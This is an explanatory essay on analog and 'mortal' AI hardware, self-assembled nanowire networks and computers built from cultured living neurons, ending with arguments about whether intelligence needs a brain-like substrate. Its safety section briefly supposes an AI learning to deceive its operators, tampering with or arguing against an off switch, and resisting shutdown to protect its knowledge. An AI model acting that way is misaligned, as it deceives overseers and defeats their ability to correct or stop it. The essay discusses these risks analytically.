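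Parallel learning matters most to a learner that needs a lot of data. Hinton told Mounk that the largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, whereas a person has about a hundred trillion connections and lives for only about two billion seconds. Backpropagation is good at fitting a lot of experience into few connections, while the brain has to learn as much as it can from little experience. A mortal machine that learned as much from limited experience as a brain does would have less need to pool its experience with others. It would still learn only from what it had encountered itself, so a group of digital machines that shared their experience could know more.

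Hinton's claim about backpropagation covers only the learning procedures people have found so far. The brain learns well, and Hinton says nobody knows how it determines which connections to strengthen. It may use a different method that learns faster from few examples. But if researchers discovered that method, they could probably run it on digital chips too, perhaps using more energy. A better learning procedure would help mortal hardware catch up only if that procedure depended on physical properties that are hard to simulate.

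### Analog chips that share their weights

An analog chip's knowledge can be copied if its network was trained in software and saved as a file. According to *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026), analog chips typically run networks that engineers have already trained this way. The IBM, EnCharge and Mythic chips described earlier are meant for this use. If one breaks, its owner can load the same file onto a replacement.

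Ulmann and colleagues argue that this copying is lossy, so developers must train the network, or at least fine-tune it, on the machine that will run it. Some methods reduce the need for training on each machine. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) describes training a network on a model of a very faulty optical chip. The network then works on any chip with milder faults, without retraining. Noise-aware training has a similar purpose on IBM's arrays.

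Mortality is therefore a matter of degree. A chip that loads a file and then makes small adjustments loses only those adjustments when it breaks, while a machine that has spent years learning everything on its own circuits loses all of it. Hinton's argument, including any safety advantage, applies fully only to the second kind of machine, and few current products resemble it.

### Whether mortal AI would be safer

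Hinton told WIRED that analog AI would be less dangerous than digital AI because its copies couldn't pool what they learn. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying of digital models, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." If one digital system discovered how to deceive its operators, for instance, every copy could have the skill after the next exchange of weights.

But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so its copies share new knowledge through their weights only if a developer retrains them. A developer worried about pooling could keep the weights fixed and still use digital chips. Mortal machines could still pool some knowledge without sharing weights, for example by writing what they learn in a shared document.

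Mortal hardware might also make it easier to get rid of a dangerous system. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton points out that a digital AI can survive even if all its hardware is destroyed, as long as someone has stored its connection strengths elsewhere. A mortal AI couldn't hide a working copy of itself in another data centre. People would still have to decide to destroy the machine, and Hinton told One Decision that an AI more intelligent than people might talk them out of using an off switch or interfere with the switch.

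A mortal AI might even have a stronger reason to resist shutdown. Operators can shut down a digital system, keep its weights and restart it later with nothing lost, but if they destroy a mortal system's device, everything it has learned is lost. If the system had any goal that depended on that knowledge, it would have a reason to protect the device. Hinton suggests that being immortal should make digital intelligences less susceptible to religion and wars.

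The case for better protection against theft is stronger. A trillion 8-bit weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Weights copied from a mortal machine would be useful only on the original device, so a thief would need to take the hardware or retrain another machine.

Anyone who can send the machine enough questions can still imitate it by training another network on its answers. Mortal hardware protects only the weights, so the owner also has to limit access to the outputs. The weights lose that protection if the owner keeps a digital version of the model as a backup.

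### Backups, rollback and testing

Developers using digital hardware rely on saved copies to recover when a part fails during training. Saved copies also let them undo a change that made a model dangerous and compare the model before and after the change.

Some analog chips would allow a limited form of rollback. A chip that can read the conductance of each cell can store the values and later write them back to the same cells. But reading the conductances accurately is difficult. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* notes that a chip can write a weight accurately only if it can read it accurately, and that leakage, interference between cells and mismatched circuits affect the readings. Different ways of reading the same cells gave different weights. A restored chip might therefore behave slightly differently than before, and the stored values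 would be of little use if the chip had failed.

A second mortal machine could serve as a partial backup if it continually imitated the first, but it would learn only the behaviour that the training examples brought out. It might lack a rare skill or fault of the original that never appeared in those examples. This makes the backup a poor replacement, and poor evidence for investigators trying to find out what went wrong.

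Testing would be harder too. If a search for a rare failure takes 3,000 runs of a minute each, 1,000 digital copies finish in three minutes, while a single mortal machine takes 50 hours. If the machine learns as it works, the tests may also change it. Engineers can run tests that would ruin a digital copy, such as training it to misbehave, and then delete it, but the same tests on mortal hardware would risk the only machine that had the knowledge.

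Each mortal machine would also need its own tests and repairs, since its circuits and history would differ from every other machine's. This would be manageable for a few machines, but a million would each need a separate inspection. The variety might, however, prevent some of the failures that identical copies share.

### Self-assembled nanowire networks

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Can Rager and Webster, which draws on research up to 2022, describes hardware that would be even harder to inspect. To make it, researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle into a different random tangle every time. Where two wires cross, an electric field can form or break a fine thread of metal, so the strength of the connection depends on the signals that have passed through it. Wires can also break and reconnect, which changes the network's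 structure.

Researchers can use such a tangled network without training it. In reservoir computing, they send signals into it, record the output at several points, and train only a simple layer that interprets the recordings. This has worked for basic image and speech recognition. Rager and Webster knew of no method that trained a network purely by changing its connections and structure. They expected engineers to start with physics-aware training, which researchers had already used to train crystals and microphones to classify sounds and images.

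Rager and Webster's main safety concern is that nobody understands the large-scale behaviour of these networks. An investigator can read every weight and intermediate result on a digital chip, but may not even know which wires connect in a random tangle of them. Rager and Webster knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the hardware level. They suggest studying how signals spread through a network. If its resistance is too high, signals die out, and if it is too low, one signal can set off an avalanche. Networks process information best at a point between these extremes, so measuring how close a network is to that point might help people monitor its abilities.

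They also worry about cheap manufacture. GPUs require clean rooms and extremely precise equipment that only a few companies can provide, so governments have some chance of tracking where the most powerful chips go. Nanowire networks might need much less. If laboratories, and later hobbyists, could make them with a benchtop kit, governments would find it harder to monitor who was developing advanced AI, and more people could take risks without anyone else's agreement.

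These concerns are about a possible future. The networks Rager and Webster describe had mainly short-term memory, which they say made long-term self-improvement less likely, and their wires were hard to control, which limited their uses. But the example weakens the idea that mortal hardware is generally safer. Its lower precision might make it cheap, which would help it spread, and the quirks that stop devices from sharing weights would also make each one hard to understand.

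### If digital rivals keep copying

Suppose one company switches to mortal hardware for safety while its competitors stay with digital chips. By Hinton's argument, the competitors' systems would learn faster, because their copies could pool what they learned and use backpropagation. The first company's AI might be harder to steal and unable to copy itself, but the most capable systems would still be digital. The world would be little safer, and the company would probably have less influence over how others developed AI.

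An agreement among all the leading developers could avoid this, but it would be hard to reach and enforce. Hinton told One Decision that he sees no chance of stopping AI development, because AI has so many good uses, and that countries couldn't monitor one another's work without access to all their servers. Every party would also be tempted to keep copying weights, which Hinton considers digital AI's greatest advantage. He is more hopeful that countries will cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, since none of them wants one.

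The parties to such an agreement could instead restrict copying on digital hardware. They could limit how many copies of a model run at once, or forbid copies from sharing weight changes, and still keep backups for testing and rollback. Such rules are easier to break than a physical limit, but the physical limit can also be bypassed. A single distillation from a mortal machine to a digital one would produce a version that could be copied indefinitely.

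## Computing with living neurons

A culture of living neurons is mortal hardware, because whatever it learns disappears when its cells die. Researchers work with such cultures because they expect neurons to learn from fewer examples than a digital network and to use far less energy. Experiments since 2022 give some support to the claim about learning. The energy saving hasn't appeared yet, because a biological computer uses nearly all its power to run electronics and keep the cells alive.

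### From stem cells to spikes

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cortical Labs, an Australian company, and Honda's European research institute. The team began with human stem cells made by reprogramming ordinary body cells. They used chemical signals to turn these into young neurons, which they froze after 30 or 40 days. They then thawed the neurons and placed them on a chip with 60 electrodes. Over another 60 days, the neurons matured and formed connections without a wiring plan.

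The cultures then had to steer a simulated animal towards food on a six-by-six grid. Each move went like this:

1. A digital program worked out where the smell of food was strongest, and recorded −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead, or +1 for right or behind.
2. It turned this reading into a rate of electrical pulses and sent the pulses to a group of electrodes in the middle of the chip.
3. It counted the spikes in three other regions of the chip, which stood for "forward", "left" and "right", and made the move whose region was most active compared with its usual level.
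4. It sent feedback, which consisted of regular bursts of pulses after a good move and random pulses after a bad one.

For a reading x, the pulse rate in step 2 is:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x + 1)/2

With a minimum of 4 pulses a second and a maximum of 40, the three readings become 4, 22 and 40 pulses a second. For step 3, suppose the three regions normally produce 100, 50 and 80 spikes, and now produce 110, 75 and 80. The second region's count has risen by half, the largest increase of the three, so the animal turns left.

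All the input electrodes pulse at the same rate and are equally far from the three output regions, so the layout of the chip does not indicate the right move. The culture has to develop different responses to slow and fast pulses. Zhou and colleagues write the whole system as y = d(b(e(x))), where e encodes the reading, b is the culture's response and d decodes the spikes. The encoder and decoder stay fixed during a test, so any improvement has to come from a change in b.

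### The Pong experiment

The design goes back to an experiment that Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They connected cultures of about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells to a simple version of Pong, an arcade game in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Spikes in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and spikes in others moved it down.

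After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball later restarted in a random direction. This feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory that living things act to make their sensations more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid misses, even without being given the aim of the game.

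Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared average hits per rally in the first 5 minutes with the last 15. Both mouse and human cultures improved. Three kinds of control didn't: chips without cells, a simulation that moved the paddle at random, and living cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball. Kidney cells, which don't produce spikes, didn't improve either.

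A t statistic measures how clearly an average differs from zero. The paper reports 6.15 for 101 mouse sessions and 10.44 for 138 human ones. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives average improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, rallies became longer in roughly 73% of the mouse sessions and 81% of the human ones. But the sessions came from only 9 mouse cultures and 11 human ones, so they weren't independent, and the result is less certain than the number of sessions suggests. The human cultures also began worse than the chips without cells, which left them more room to improve, though they finished ahead of every control group.

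In a follow-up experiment that varied the feedback, cultures that received the usual pulses improved during a session. Those that got silence instead didn't improve significantly, though they ended up playing better than cultures that got no feedback and only sensed the ball.

The digital side of the system did little processing. It compared activity in the two sets of regions, after adjusting for cultures that were naturally more active on one side, and had no trained layer to interpret the spikes. But electronics can still accidentally produce results that look like learning. In a pilot study, the system sometimes recorded its own pulses as spikes, and Kagan and colleagues suspected that this had helped chips without cells to play. In the main experiment, they ignored the recordings whenever the system sent a pulse.

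The skill was modest and short-lived. A rally counted as long if it had more than three hits, and the cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each new session. The researchers also knew which condition they were testing, although they hid the conditions where they could before the final analysis.

The most disputed word in the paper is "sentience", which it defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learns its owner's habits would arguably meet that definition, but most people use the word for the ability to feel. The experiment measured only spikes and paddle movements, which are evidence of learning but not of feeling. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the results didn't justify claims of intelligence or sentience. Kagan and colleagues defended their use of the term in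 a published reply. The website of Cortical Labs, where Kagan is chief scientist, now links to a letter seeking consensus on terminology.

### How much the neurons contribute

Other designs rely more on digital software. Hongwei Cai and colleagues described one, Brainoware, in 2023. It used a brain organoid, a small ball of neural tissue grown from stem cells, for reservoir computing, as other researchers have used nanowire networks. The system could recognize speech and predict the values of a nonlinear equation. The organoid's connections changed with experience, but the researchers still had to train a digital layer to match the tissue's patterns of activity to answers.

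In a 2026 *Cell Reports* study, Ash Robbins and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. Most organoids did better when a reinforcement-learning program chose the training pulses than when the pulses were random or absent. The improvement depended on the software as well as on changes in the tissue. In a 2026 preprint, Alon Loeffler and colleagues at Cortical Labs report that the decoding method affects how well cultures classify handwritten digits. A score alone is therefore weak evidence of what the cells have learned.

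Some of the strongest claims for neurons are that they need little practice to learn. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared the Pong cultures with digital reinforcement-learning programs and concluded that the cultures learned more from the same limited amount of play.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison on the food-finding task, testing the cultures against a deep Q-network (DQN), a digital program that learns by trial and error how much reward each move is likely to bring. They tuned the DQN by trying about 9,500 settings. With equal practice, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in one long game and 1.25 times as much in five short games with rests between them. The DQN needed at least four times as many games to match the cultures' score after five. Given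 up to 200 times as many games, the DQN levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score.

The comparison covers only the most successful settings. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength and timing on 26 cultures, and only 12 combinations reliably produced learning. With the top 1% of settings, the cultures' moves matched the smell reading 39% of the time in the first game and 53% in the fifth. Guessing would match it 33% of the time. With the top 10% of settings, the match rate rose only from 35% to 42%.

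Two controls suggest that the neurons were responsible. Chips without cells matched the reading only about 10% of the time and hardly improved. When the researchers decoded the best cultures' recordings again with the three regions swapped, the upward trend disappeared on average. This second test is weaker than it looks, because they had picked those recordings for scoring well with the correct decoder, and the best results in any large set of noisy trials would look worse if repeated. Settings found with some cultures also produced learning in others, which is more convincing.

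*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unusual computing hardware, says that sensing, computation and adaptation in the Pong experiment emerge jointly from the culture and its interface, so nobody can say exactly how much of the result is due to the neurons. Fewer than 1% of the settings worked, and people and optimization software had to search extensively before the neurons could learn from little practice. The DQN also needed tuning, but its trials took seconds of computer time, while the search with living cultures took more than 4,000 hours of play.

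### The CL1 and the Singapore rack

Cortical Labs sells its CL1 machine for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Capital Brief's *The Australian startup building computers out of human brains* calls it a "body in a box" because it has artificial kidneys and a waste system to keep the neurons alive. Customers can write ordinary programs that stimulate the cells and read their spikes, on their own CL1 or over the internet.

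In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported that Cortical Labs had opened a small biological data centre in Melbourne and was building another in Singapore. The company showed the Singapore prototype on 6 August with the data-centre operator DayOne and the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine, 2026). The prototype is a single rack of 20 CL1 units. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) points out that the NUS announcement promised energy savings but gave no energy figures.

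Reports differ on how many neurons each unit contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800,000, or 16 million for the rack, which it compares to a frog's brain. The 800,000 figure probably comes from the Pong experiment, which used about that many mouse cells on a different chip. For the CL1, Zhou and colleagues describe placing 100,000 neurons of each of two types on a chip, or 200,000 in total. Some of their cultures left out one type, so they may have had only half as many. The best figure is therefore 200,000 per unit, or about 4 million for the rack, though this counts the cells placed on the chip rather than those that survived.

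Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* that by October 2026 Cortical Labs had also used cultured neurons to control a robot dog. Demonstrations like this one, or the game Doom on a CL1, show that the interface works. To find out how much the neurons contribute, researchers would also have to run the robot or the game with no cells on the chip, as they did for Pong.

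### Linking fifteen cultures

Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a larger system that links 15 CL1 units, at a conference in Washington on 26 and 27 October 2026. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) reports the company's preliminary results. On a symbol recognition task, linking seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%. On a task that involved guiding a character across a grid, the best single unit got 40% of the maximum score. Letting several units decide each move together raised the score to about 70%, and giving groups of units different parts of the task raised it to about 80%.

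Simple voting could explain the result with symbols. If seven units are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority will be right 96.7% of the time. With ten symbols to choose from, the wrong votes usually scatter, so three correct votes are often enough to win, and accuracy reaches about 99.5%. Identical digital copies would gain nothing from voting, so the differences between cultures are useful here.

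Voting explains less of the improvement on the grid. The company says that the linked cultures divided the work among themselves without being taught to, but it would need to publish controls to support this. A DQN scored about 32% in the same test. If the task and amount of practice resembled those in Zhou and colleagues' study, a DQN with much more practice might come close to HIVE's 80%.

Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence based on living neurons might arrive before AGI, because biological systems are efficient and have benefited from evolution. Four years later, the published systems that followed theirs select one of three moves on a small grid. Bloomberg described the technology as years or decades away from competing with mainstream chips.

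### Energy per neuron

Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. Divided among 200,000 neurons, that is about 114 microwatts each. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if it uses 20 watts, each neuron gets about 0.00023 microwatts. The CL1 uses roughly 490,000 times as much power per neuron. At the company's rounded figure of 25 watts and the higher count of 800,000 neurons, it would still use about 31 microwatts per neuron, or 134,000 times as much as the brain does.

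Nearly all of that power runs the equipment around the cells. If cultured neurons use as much energy as neurons in a brain, 200,000 of them need about 47 millionths of a watt, or 0.0002% of what the unit draws. A brain also needs life support, but the whole human body uses only about 100 watts at rest, five times what the brain uses.

A larger culture could spread the power used by the pumps and electronics over more cells. But a 22.7-watt unit would need about 98 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, to match the brain's power per neuron. Today's cultures are thin layers, and thick tissue dies in the middle unless it has something like blood vessels. The computer would also need more electrodes to use the extra cells.

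Energy per task is a better comparison than power per neuron, which doesn't measure useful work. With the settings that worked best, a culture received pulses for 2 or 4 seconds per move, then feedback for twice as long. Each move therefore took 6 to 12 seconds, and the unit used 136 to 272 joules. The DQN had a single hidden layer of eight artificial neurons and needed only a few dozen multiplications to choose a move. If a phone drawing 5 watts took a millisecond to choose a move and learn from it, which is longer than it would need, it would use 0.005 joules, about 27,000 times less than the unit's 136 joules. Even if the DQN needed four times as many moves to learn, it would use about 7,000 times less energy in total.

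Stan and IO+ compare the rack's 800 to 1,000 watts with the 100 kilowatts or more that a rack of AI chips can use. The comparison means little unless the two racks can do similar work, and IO+ notes that nobody has published benchmarks for the biological one. Zhou and colleagues also advise against comparing neurons with chips by operations per watt, since neurons don't do arithmetic and nobody knows how to measure their capacity. Cultures might still be worth using for their advantage in learning when practice is risky, for instance if a robot could break every time it makes a mistake, though the robot would probably use more energy.

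### Repeating a result with living cells

In the formula y = d(b(e(x))), a digital chip could run the encoder, e, and the decoder, d, identically every time. The culture's response, b, changes with each pulse and also when nobody is using the culture. To treat the system as deterministic, an engineer would have to count the state of every cell and connection as part of the input. No instrument can measure all of that, and nobody could restore that state afterwards.

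Researchers can therefore reproduce only averages. Zhou and colleagues tested each setting on several cultures at once and used the combined score. Their simulated games started from the same random seed and so repeated exactly, which meant that differences between runs of a setting came from the cells and the hardware. Performance also varies over time. WATTBA cites Kagan as saying that a useful system can't rely on one culture working perfectly every time. In the Pong experiment, cultures that were much more active on one side of the chip played no better than the controls, even though the software adjusted for the imbalance.

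The cells also wear out. IO+ reports that, according to Cortical Labs, they work for about six months. A rack of 20 units would then need about 40 new cultures a year. Since each takes 60 days to mature on its chip, about seven replacements would have to be growing at any time. Neural tissue can live much longer. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, describes organoids that scientists kept for five years to study ageing. The organoids didn't have to perform a task, so the result doesn't show that a working culture could last as long.

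The laboratory freezes young neurons before they have formed a network, so freezing doesn't back up what a culture has learned. A thawed vial supplies new cells, which form different connections and have to learn from the start. The Pong cultures lost most of their skill even between sessions, which suggests that they had little lasting learning to back up.

Investigators can still record what happened. Zhou and colleagues decoded old recordings with the regions swapped, showing that investigators can replay saved spikes through a changed digital decoder as often as they like. This would let them find a fault in the decoder, but to find a fault in the culture they would have to test the living cells again, and by then the cells would have changed. They could test other cultures instead, but one culture passing a safety test would be weak evidence that the next would pass. Today's cultures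 are far too limited for these problems to be dangerous, but in a biological AGI they would remove most of the advantages of replay and rollback.

### Whether a culture could feel anything

If a culture can feel, using it as a computer could harm it. *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper about the Pong experiment, argues for caution on the basis of the experimenters' own theory, the free energy principle. According to that theory, the cells act to avoid the random pulses. If the theory is right and also explains feelings, the pulses might be unpleasant.

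Learning to avoid a stimulus doesn't show that it hurts. The DQN also learned to avoid penalties, and few people think a network with eight hidden neurons suffers. The case for special concern about cultures therefore depends mainly on what they are made of. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* describes organoids whose electrical activity resembles an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain waves from the scalp. This is a real similarity to the human brain, but people also produce brain waves under deep anaesthesia, so brain waves alone don't show consciousness.

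The number of cells isn't enough to judge whether a culture has feelings either. A CL1 has more neurons than a fruit fly, which has about 140,000, and some researchers think that insects may have feelings. But a fly's neurons form an organized brain that controls a body. Kagan and colleagues describe their flat cultures as incredibly simple in structure compared with the brains of even small animals. The cultures have no pain receptors or separate regions for processing emotion.

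In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research similarly found no biological evidence that neural organoids were conscious or could feel pain, so it didn't require specialized ethical review for them. It also told researchers to watch for new issues as organoids matured for longer or as laboratories joined several together. HIVE joins 15 cultures, though with wires and software instead of living tissue. The guidelines cover research, but a company that rents out thousands of cultures might also need rules about how customers treat them.

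A cautious laboratory could try to teach its cultures without random pulses, but it would probably get worse results, as Kagan and colleagues did when they replaced the pulses with silence. Whether worse results are acceptable depends on how likely the cells are to feel anything, which no test can yet establish.

### What donors agreed to

The people whose cells become neurons can certainly be harmed, at least by having their tissue used in ways they would have refused. Both human cell lines in the Pong experiment came from the foreskins of newborn boys, who couldn't consent themselves. Kagan and colleagues obtained the lines under transfer agreements and followed Australia's national rules for research on humans. According to the University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing*, the CL1's neurons come from stem cells donated by volunteers.

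Stem cells can multiply almost indefinitely, so one donation could supply every CL1 the company ever sells. Someone who gave cells for medical research might not expect them to be used to play Doom, control a robot or earn money for a data centre. The cells also carry the donor's genome, which a buyer with the right equipment could read. Under broad consent, donors agree to research that nobody has yet planned. This makes new experiments possible, but donors can't judge uses that didn't exist when they signed.

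A better consent form would mention computing and commercial sale, and would explain what happens if the donor withdraws consent. Withdrawal is easy while the cells are in one freezer. Once a company has shipped cultures to customers, it could stop making new ones from that donor's line and let the existing ones live out their six months.

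## Whether general intelligence needs a brain-like substrate

People are the clearest example of general intelligence, and their brains are noisy, alive and use little energy. Some researchers conclude that an intelligent machine needs some of the same properties. This could mean that digital machines can't have general intelligence at all, that they could in principle but would need more energy and equipment than anyone could supply, or only that brain-like hardware would do the job better. The brain's low power use is a reason to think brain-like hardware would be better, but it doesn't show that digital machines can't be intelligent.

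### Dyson's case for nondeterministic machines

In Edge's *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, George Dyson writes that no individual deterministic machine will ever think in the sense that people do, because creative thinking requires a machine that can make mistakes, abandon logic from one moment to the next, and learn. But he thinks networks of deterministic machines, which can be nondeterministic as a whole, can learn to think.

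Under Lee's definition of determinism, this exception is possible because messages between machines arrive at unpredictable times, so a network can respond to the same input in several ways. But the exception weakens Dyson's rule, because one large deterministic computer can simulate a thousand small ones and use a seeded pseudorandom number generator to choose the message delays. If irregular timing helps the real network think, equally irregular timing should help the simulated one.

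The other abilities on Dyson's list don't require nondeterministic hardware either. A deterministic program can make mistakes, and it can learn, since training consists of arithmetic. It also doesn't have to reason by strict logic, because a neural network weighs many pieces of evidence at once, whatever chip it runs on.

Dyson also uses the word "analog" more broadly than chip designers do. *The Third Law* describes a live traffic map that drivers use in exchange for reporting their own speed and location. The map then influences the traffic, although nobody controls the whole system. Dyson counts this as analog computing because the important information is in the pattern of connections and the rate of signals, even though every device is digital. By that standard, a language model running on thousands of GPUs may already be analog. Dyson accepts that thinking machines might be analog processes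 running on digital parts, so his view gives engineers no reason to replace digital chips.

### Chaos in the brain

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, bases a similar conclusion on physics. In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Heninger points out that engineers work hard to protect every bit from microscopic randomness, whereas brains have no such protection. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the formula 4x(1 − x). If the brain is chaotic at every scale, the random motion of a few molecules could eventually change what a person does. Heninger doubts that a deterministic program with a simple random number generator can model such a system well, and considers AGI "extraordinarily difficult or impossible". Heninger's definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires a machine that can do anything a person can do, but better.

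*Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, reviews the evidence for chaos. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, the neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, only every second response was the same, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, the responses became chaotic. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, an error of one part in a billion would grow to full size in less than a third of a second.

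The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Recordings made during epileptic seizures are plainly chaotic, but researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is, because some kinds of noise produce similar recordings.

Chaos makes it impossible to predict everything a particular person will do, but an AGI doesn't have to predict or duplicate a particular person. A weather program can generate a year of realistic weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year. Even a perfect copy of a chaotic brain would soon behave differently from the original, but it would be no less intelligent.

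Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a related objection in an online exchange with Heninger. Byrnes argued that people can design rockets because their brains run learning algorithms that pick up regularities in the world. In his view, chaos can't explain this ability because it has no predictable benefit beyond that of a random number generator. He therefore expects that programmers could write code that works on the same principles as the brain's learning algorithms.

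Heninger replied with an analogy to quantum computers, which can factor large numbers by a method that ordinary computers can imitate only with an enormous amount of computation. Neurons might likewise perform some useful operation that is very slow on a digital chip. Byrnes found this possible but implausible. Mathematicians knew slow ways to factor numbers on ordinary computers long before anyone built a quantum computer, but nobody had even a slow program for AGI. Byrnes therefore thought researchers lacked the necessary knowledge, not the right kind of chip.

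Experiments on rabbits offer Heninger some support. The neurons that process smells in rabbits normally fire chaotically, but when a rabbit smells something it has learned to recognize, they settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos lets the brain store many such patterns and reach any of them quickly. If they are right, chaos does more than supply random numbers. But a digital computer can also run chaotic equations. Its simulated neurons wouldn't follow exactly the same path as the rabbit's, but they could settle into the same regular patterns.

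A quantum process in the brain would be harder to simulate. Birds seem to use quantum effects to sense the Earth's magnetic field, but Heninger and Johnson knew of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. Heninger also notes that nobody had managed to emulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone understands neurons well. It is weaker evidence that digital computers can't emulate them, because researchers may not know enough about how the worm's neurons affect one another.

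### Infinite precision and noise

In theory, an analog network can compute things that no digital computer can. The usual benchmark is the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), the power of a network with feedback loops depends on the type of numbers used as its weights. If the weights are whole numbers, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. If they are fractions, it can simulate any Turing machine. If they can be any real numbers, including those with endless digits that follow no rule, it can do more than a Turing machine.

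The extra power comes from storing answers in the digits of a weight. Suppose we number all possible computer programs and write 1 for each program that eventually stops and 0 for each that runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no computer program can work out this whole list. But the list could form the digits of a single weight, such as 0.0110…, and a network that can read the digits one at a time could look up any answer. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, use a more efficient version of this method. A single weight encodes a separate circuit for every possible input length, and a network of about 1,000 neurons finds the circuit that matches its input's length and runs it.

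Whoever sets the weight has to know the answers already or be extraordinarily lucky, because the network doesn't find them. The weight also has to be extremely precise. Siegelmann and Sontag show that the number of digits the network needs grows in proportion to the number of steps it takes. By the earlier formula for thermal noise, storing one value to 100 bits would take more energy than the Sun gives off in six million years. Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledge that their result may have nothing to do with human thought, because neurons are usually considered imprecise. They also suggest that the limits on precision might apply only to what an observer can measure, not to what happens inside the system.

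Noise removes the advantage. Maass and Orponen prove in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any reasonable kind of analog noise, however small, reduces these networks to finite automata. Suppose a neuron's signal lies between 0 and 1, and noise shifts it by up to 0.01 at each step. Two signals less than 0.02 apart may then be indistinguishable, so the neuron has only about 50 reliably different values. Ten such neurons have about 10¹⁷ combinations, a large but finite number. The result holds however long the network runs, even if it only has to be right more than half the time by some fixed margin.

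*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) notes that some kinds of noise can even leave a network weaker than a finite automaton. Maass and Sontag proved this in 1999 for noise that follows a bell curve and so can occasionally produce an error of any size.

This doesn't make analog machines inferior to digital ones, because a real digital computer has limited memory and so is a finite automaton too. In *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) compare the two kinds of machine by their memory, the most information a system can carry from one moment to the next. For a value between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, this is roughly log₂(1/ε) bits, so noise of 0.001 leaves about 10 bits. They propose as a general law that memory limits what any physical system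 can compute, even with unlimited time. They also prove that if a system has a bounded range of states and any noise, a computer can calculate its long-run statistics.

If the brain is a system of this kind, a digital machine could in principle reproduce its typical behaviour, so the mathematics does not support the claim that only analog hardware can be intelligent. But the calculation could still take far more time or memory than anyone has.

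### Chirimuuta's argument from efficiency

Philosophers call a process medium-independent if it doesn't depend on any particular material. Chess is an example, because it is the same game with wooden pieces or on a screen. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) gives digestion as an example of a process that isn't medium-independent, since it depends on particular physical processes acting on food. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta asks whether copying the brain's abilities in another material would be practical.

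In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta calls a system's function practically medium-independent if someone can write a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells. The description must also account for all the system's known capabilities. Otherwise, the function is practically medium-dependent. A mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed could run Microsoft Word in principle, but nobody could build one big and fast enough.

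Her argument about the brain goes roughly like this:

1. Energy and materials were scarce throughout the evolution of brains.
2. A system processes information most cheaply when it uses as many of its material's physical properties as possible.
3. A function can move to a very different material only if it ignores most of those properties.
4. Evolution therefore almost certainly produced brains whose functions can't feasibly move to a very different material.
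5. A full description of what the brain can do has to include much of its chemistry, and simulating that chemistry digitally would take far too many resources.
6. Human-like AGI on digital hardware is therefore not feasible.

The first premise is well supported. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, so a wasteful design would have been a serious disadvantage.

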